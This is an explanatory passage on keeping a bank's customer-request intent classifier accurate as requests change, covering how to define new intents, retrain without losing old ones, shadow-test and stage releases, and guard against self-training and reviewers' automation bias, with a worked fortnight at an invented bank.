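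A new intent needs a definition that distinguishes it from similar intents. Staff should label messages on both sides of that boundary, including those the classifier confidently assigned to other intents. If they label only flagged messages, the classifier will learn to recognise new requests like the ones it flagged, but may keep misrouting those that look ordinary. Some older training messages may also belong under the new intent and need relabelling.

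### Retraining, testing and release

An encoder classifier trained only on the new messages may get worse at recognising the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The easiest remedy is to train it on old and new examples together. A nearest-example classifier only needs the new examples added to its store, and a prompted model needs new instructions, but both still have to pass the same tests.

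The bank should correct any labels in its standing test set that the new list of intents makes wrong, then rerun the test. It should also test the updated model on messages received since the change, to see whether the update solves the problem. The bank must recalculate its thresholds and conformal cut-off, because the old values came from the old model's scores.

It can then run the new version on live messages while the old one still decides what happens. Staff need to label only messages on which the two disagree, because the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. If the versions disagree on a share $d$ of messages, and staff label $m$ of those disagreements at random, the gain in accuracy is about

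$$\Delta = d \cdot \frac{w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}}}{m}$$

where $w_{\text{new}}$ and $w_{\text{old}}$ are the numbers of messages that only the new version or only the old version got right.

After that, the bank can release the new version to a small share of customers, then to everyone. It needs to keep the old model, its thresholds and its list of intents together, so that it can restore all of them within minutes. It should practise restoring them once, because other software may have come to depend on a label the old model doesn't have.

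### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

A bank could update its classifier at fixed intervals or whenever an alarm signals a change. None of the studies described here compares the two approaches on a bank's requests. In the year-long test on forum questions, quarterly retraining kept the classifier useful, but much of each improvement disappeared before the next update.

With a detector that has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, the invented bank's new product adds 3,000 hand-overs and 800 misrouted requests a week. At £5 per hand-over and £20 per misrouted request, that costs £31,000 a week. If the bank updates the classifier quarterly, a product launched at a random point in the quarter waits an average of six and a half weeks for the next update, at a total cost of about £200,000.

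Alarms react faster but miss slow changes. Suppose accuracy falls by a quarter of a point each month. Even if the bank combines four weeks of audits, the smallest fall it can reliably detect is about 1.4 points, which would take between five and six months. A quarterly update would correct much of this decline before any alarm went off.

The bank should also investigate an alarm rather than retrain the classifier automatically. If card payments fail for a morning, a classifier retrained on that day's messages may learn that almost every vague complaint concerns a declined card. The bank would then have to undo the update when payments work again. Every release could also introduce new errors, so retraining after every false alarm could do more harm than good.

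It is therefore best to update the classifier every quarter, and again when staff have confirmed a lasting change. When the bank itself makes a change, such as a new product or fee, the team can write the new intent before launch without waiting for either update, as ANZ's staff did when they prepared for questions about the higher contactless limit. Invented examples won't cover everything customers say, but they let the classifier assign the first requests to the new intent.

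### Training on the classifier's own decisions

The bank has a record of every intent the classifier has chosen. Using that record as training data is less expensive than having staff label requests, but it reinforces the classifier's mistakes. For example, if the classifier sent 800 questions about gold to the savings form, the record contains 800 questions with the label "open a savings account". A model trained on them learns to repeat the mistake, probably with higher confidence. If the test labels come from the same record, the bank will also count each repeated mistake as a correct answer.

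Wang and Mine seem at first to show that this works. They trained a classifier on 57 of BANKING77's intents and let it flag messages from the other 20. They then grouped the flagged messages with k-means, which placed 81.2% of them correctly, and retrained the classifier, using its own predictions as labels for the old intents and the k-means groups as labels for the new ones. The retrained model had an F1 score of 91.8 over all intents, and its score on the old ones fell from 93.6 to 93.5. With ordinary training instead of contrastive learning, the overall score was 79.6.

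The test conditions were favourable, however. All the messages came from the same collection, so customers' wording didn't change and the classifier's labels for the old intents were mostly right. The researchers also had examples of unfamiliar requests to use in setting the flagging threshold. The separate scores for old and new intents, 93.5 and 92.5, are both higher than the overall score, so they probably exclude some cases where the classifier confused old intents with new ones. Under real drift, the classifier would be least accurate on the changed messages, which are the most important ones for the update.

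Other records can contain the same errors. A customer who stops writing may have got help or given up. The team that received a request may have dealt with it even though it belonged elsewhere. The bank gets more reliable evidence when an employee moves a request to another team or a customer chooses an option in a clarification question. These cases cover only some messages, so the bank should also add its randomly chosen audit messages to the training data, except those it needs for testing.

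### Staff who stop noticing errors

Staff can also repeat the classifier's mistakes when labelling requests if they see its answer first. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, which researchers call automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

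Bank employees may be more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks like those in their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the result. Still, an expert who checks hundreds of routine messages a week may lose concentration. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have begun to worry about employees missing errors because the AI is usually right.

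Even moderate inattention would weaken the weekly audit. Suppose staff see the classifier's answer and miss 30% of its errors. If true accuracy is 95%, a sample of 400 contains 20 errors, but staff record 14 and report 96.5%. If accuracy falls to 92%, they record about 22 of the 32 errors and report 94.4%. The reported fall is 2.1 percentage points instead of 3, too small for a single week's audit to detect reliably.

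The easiest remedy is to hide the classifier's answer until the employee has chosen a label. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Choosing a label first takes no longer for a short message, because the employee has to read it anyway.

Some tasks don't allow this, such as approving an action that the software has already prepared. For these, the bank can insert deliberate errors, which Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment* suggests as practice for reviewers. If staff catch 14 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about 30% of real ones. With only 20, the estimate could be off by 20 percentage points, so the bank should combine results from several weeks.

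Careful checks also cost money. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. He sells technology to banks, but he reasonably suggests concentrating human checks where they change the outcome.

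### A fortnight at the invented bank

One Monday, the invented bank starts selling gold and investment funds in its app without telling the team that runs the classifier. The system normally flags about 930 messages a day, but that day it flags about 1,360. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 60, so an alarm goes off on Tuesday morning.

An analyst reads 100 of Monday's flagged messages. About 34 concern the new product, 17 are other out-of-scope requests and 49 are false alarms. The analyst calls the product team and learns the reason for the rise. The change will clearly last, so the analyst's team decides not to wait for the quarterly update.

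On Tuesday afternoon, the team adds a temporary keyword rule that sends investment questions to staff. The first draft matches "fund", which would also catch messages about refunds and insufficient funds, so the final rule matches "gold" and a few longer phrases instead. It catches three-quarters of the product questions that the detector misses, which reduces the number misrouted from about 115 a day to about 30.

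On Wednesday, the team sorts the 2,700 messages flagged on Monday and Tuesday into 40 groups. A language model drafts a summary of each group, and staff read ten messages from each. In three groups, customers ask how to buy gold or funds, what it costs, and why an order hasn't gone through. A fourth group contains 180 spoken reports of lost cards.

The same help page covers the questions about buying and about costs, so the bank groups them under one new intent, "investment question". Delayed orders need a person who can look them up, so the bank creates a second intent, "investment order problem", and always sends these requests to staff. It adds the spoken reports as new examples of "report a lost card". The classifier now has 52 intents.

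On Thursday and Friday, two employees independently label 600 messages without seeing the classifier's output. Half come from the flagged groups and half from requests that the classifier sorted with high confidence, including several investment questions that it sent to the savings form. Labelling takes a total of 20 staff hours. The team trains the classifier on messages from Monday to Wednesday and keeps Thursday's for testing.

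The new version is ready the following Monday. On the standing test set of 1,000 messages, it corrects 15 of the old version's errors and makes 12 new ones. McNemar's test statistic is (12 − 15)²/27, or 0.33, which shows no sign of an overall loss. But two of the 12 new errors are misclassified fraud reports. In one, the customer wrote "There's an order on my account I didn't make", and the new version labels this an investment order problem.

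The team doesn't release the model. On Tuesday, it adds 40 older fraud reports that mention orders or purchases and retrains the model. Both messages now get the right label. Since the team chose the extra examples because of those two errors, it also tests the model on fraud reports it hasn't used before, and finds no further problem.

On Wednesday, both versions classify the day's 14,300 messages, but the bank still acts only on the old version's results. The versions disagree on 6% of the messages. Staff label 300 of the disagreements and find that only the new version is right on 195, only the old one on 30, and neither on 75. The estimated gain is 6% × (195 − 30)/300, or 3.3 percentage points, give or take about half a point. Staff would have needed to label about 8,000 messages to measure the gain as precisely from a random sample of all messages.

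On Thursday, 10% of customers get the new version. They send about 1,400 messages a day, enough to reveal a broken link or an overloaded team. If fraud reports make up 0.5% of requests, only about seven of those messages will be fraud reports, so the team still relies on its separate fraud tests. On Friday, half of customers get the new version. The team changes nothing over the weekend, when fewer staff are available to deal with a failure.

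The team moves the remaining customers to the new version on Monday, two weeks after the product launch. It keeps the old version ready and removes the keyword rule, which would otherwise keep sending investment questions to staff. It also recalculates the baselines for its alarms, because with the old ones the alarms would flag the new product's ordinary traffic as a change every week.
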